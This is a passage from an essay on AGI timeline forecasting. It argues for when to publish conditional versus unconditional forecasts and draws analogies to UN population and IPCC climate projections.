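The RAND review also defines HLMI in two ways. Its summary defines HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task, which is close to what the 2023 survey asked about. Its methods chapter defines the same survey's HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is the much easier milestone from Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier. A reader who takes 2047 as the date for the easier milestone will think AI researchers are more sceptical than they are.

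Differences in definition and differences in conditions can have opposite effects on the gap between two forecasts. Sarma and colleagues think that platforms' dates are probably too early for most ideas of AGI, because a platform has to choose narrow tests that someone can check. Matching the milestones would therefore bring the Metaculus and survey dates closer together, but matching the conditions moves them further apart, so correcting only the conditions could make the comparison more misleading.

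Definitions can shift even within one person's record. The AI Futures Project published a graph of Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018. The November 2020 entry was originally his date for a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry was for the automation of 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. The graph is still a fair guide to how his views changed, but it would be a mistake to read much into a one-year shift.

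### Averaging the two kinds

Averaging the dates 2030, 2033 and 2047 gives late 2036, which is too early for the actual world and, because the Metaculus date allows for interruptions, somewhat too late for a world without them. Using the converted dates for the model and the survey raises the average to between 2038 and 2040.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 if nothing interrupts the work, and that there is a 30% chance of an interruption that would rule it out by then. One publishes the conditional forecast of 50%, and the other publishes the unconditional forecast of 35% (0.7 × 0.5). A reader might mistake the 15-point gap for a disagreement about AI. Averaging the two forecasts gives 42.5%, which is the unconditional forecast of someone who sees only a 15% chance of an interruption (0.85 × 0.5), half the chance that both forecasters give it.

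If war over Taiwan became more likely, the second forecaster would lower the 35% but the first would keep the conditional 50%, so the average of the two would fall by only half as much as it should. The average would also rise if a third forecaster published a conditional 50%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging for a different reason. They think officials learn more from the forecasters' views about technological change, such as whether today's methods will be enough to reach AGI, than from an average of the dates.

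It is also a mistake to treat agreement between conditional forecasts as evidence that their shared conditions will hold. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made three estimates of when AI would automate coding, based on the lengths of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three dates were close together, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That is reasonable for a forecast of what is technically feasible. But a long chip blockade would disrupt all three trends, so their agreement is no evidence that a blockade won't happen.

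### The case for publishing conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts separate claims about technology from claims about politics. Sarma and colleagues trace expert disagreement to three main questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast the economy would adopt it, and how quickly AI would improve afterwards. They mention moratoriums only as something that might slow adoption. Two experts could agree on all three questions and still publish dates several years apart because only one allowed for a war. If both published conditional dates, readers could see that they agreed about the technology.

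Conditional questions also make it easier for people to limit their forecasts to what they know. A machine learning researcher may have a good sense of how much harder the remaining problems are, but no better idea than anyone else of what China will do about Taiwan. A survey that asks for an unconditional date makes the researcher combine guesses about both into one number, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

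Conditional forecasts also suit policy decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

A forecast that assumes no catastrophe gives the official only part of what they need. They also need a date for AGI if a slowdown is in place, and a condition that separates regulation from wars and pandemics.

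Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a schedule. A forecast of an early AGI date might attract investment in the same way. If the forecast includes a condition about regulation, the forecaster doesn't have to predict how governments will react to the date, but investors can still react to it.

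### The case for publishing unconditional forecasts

The main practical argument for unconditional forecasts is that readers forget conditions. Lifland and colleagues titled their November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they left that condition out of the title, the part most people would see.

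Two days later, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, included the condition in its text but not in its headline, which said that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year. The article's one-line description also said that the forecast had moved five months earlier, but the five months measured how far the real acceleration from AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Newspapers similarly confused the *AI 2027* team's most likely year with its medians. The AI Futures Project names The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror among those that made the error, but accepts that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Some of the same newspapers also treated the default setting on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the project had stated there that the setting used Eli Lifland's numbers.

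Specialists make such mistakes too. The RAND review states in a footnote that Kokotajlo's date moved from about 2027 to about 2030, citing the AI Futures Project's correction, but the correction gives his median in April 2025 as 2028. If careful researchers can get a date wrong by a year while citing a page written to prevent that error, a condition in a chart's caption is unlikely to reach the public.

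Quoting only the date loses less information when the forecast is unconditional. A reader who takes an unconditional "2033" as a forecast for the actual world understands it correctly, but a reader who takes a conditional "2047" the same way misunderstands it, usually by expecting AGI too soon.

Unconditional forecasts are also easier to score, because nobody has to decide whether a condition held. This advantage is limited, since forecasters can test a conditional forecast's early predictions while the condition still holds. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised this estimate to about 75%.

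The grade depends partly on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted every prediction separately. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period between automated coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Readers can learn a good deal about the scenario from these grades without waiting to see whether a war intervenes, though they can't learn whether leaving out wars was wise.

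On balance, a forecaster who publishes one number for the general public should make it unconditional, while one writing for officials or other modellers should lead with the conditional forecast. Publishing both, along with the probability of an interruption, takes one more sentence and lets readers convert the conditional forecast using their own estimate of the risk of war.

### Population and climate projections

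Demographers and climate scientists have published long-range conditional projections for decades. The United Nations publishes its main population projection alongside alternatives with names such as "zero migration" and "constant fertility". The zero-migration projection is hard to quote without its condition, because its name includes the condition. An AGI forecaster could do the same by calling a date the "no-interruption median".

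The UN also publishes 80% and 95% intervals around its main population projection. It estimates them from how births and deaths have varied, mostly since 1950. The intervals therefore account for ordinary surprises but give little guidance about a disaster worse than any in that period, such as a nuclear war. AGI timeline models that extend recent trends have the same limitation, and they rely on a much shorter record.

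The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projects a range of warming for each of several emissions scenarios. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves, partly because emissions depend on what governments choose. This keeps the physics separate from the politics, and supporters of conditional AGI forecasts want a similar separation.

Readers sometimes treat a conditional projection as an unconditional forecast. Many researchers and journalists described RCP8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions, as "business as usual", as if the world were heading there without new policies. The climate scenarios had no probabilities attached, so readers had to judge for themselves which was most likely, and many chose the most alarming. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 had become increasingly implausible and that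 scientists should stop presenting it as the likely outcome.

The IPCC's treatment of volcanoes is a better example for AGI forecasters. A large eruption cools the planet for a while, but nobody can predict its date, so the standard projections include only an average level of volcanic activity. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore states separately that at least one large eruption is likely this century and that it would lower temperatures for one to three years. Readers can then see what the projections leave out, how likely it is and how much difference it would make. A forecaster whose model points to 2030 could likewise add that an invasion of Taiwan has a 13–22% chance of happening within five years and might delay AGI by about three years.
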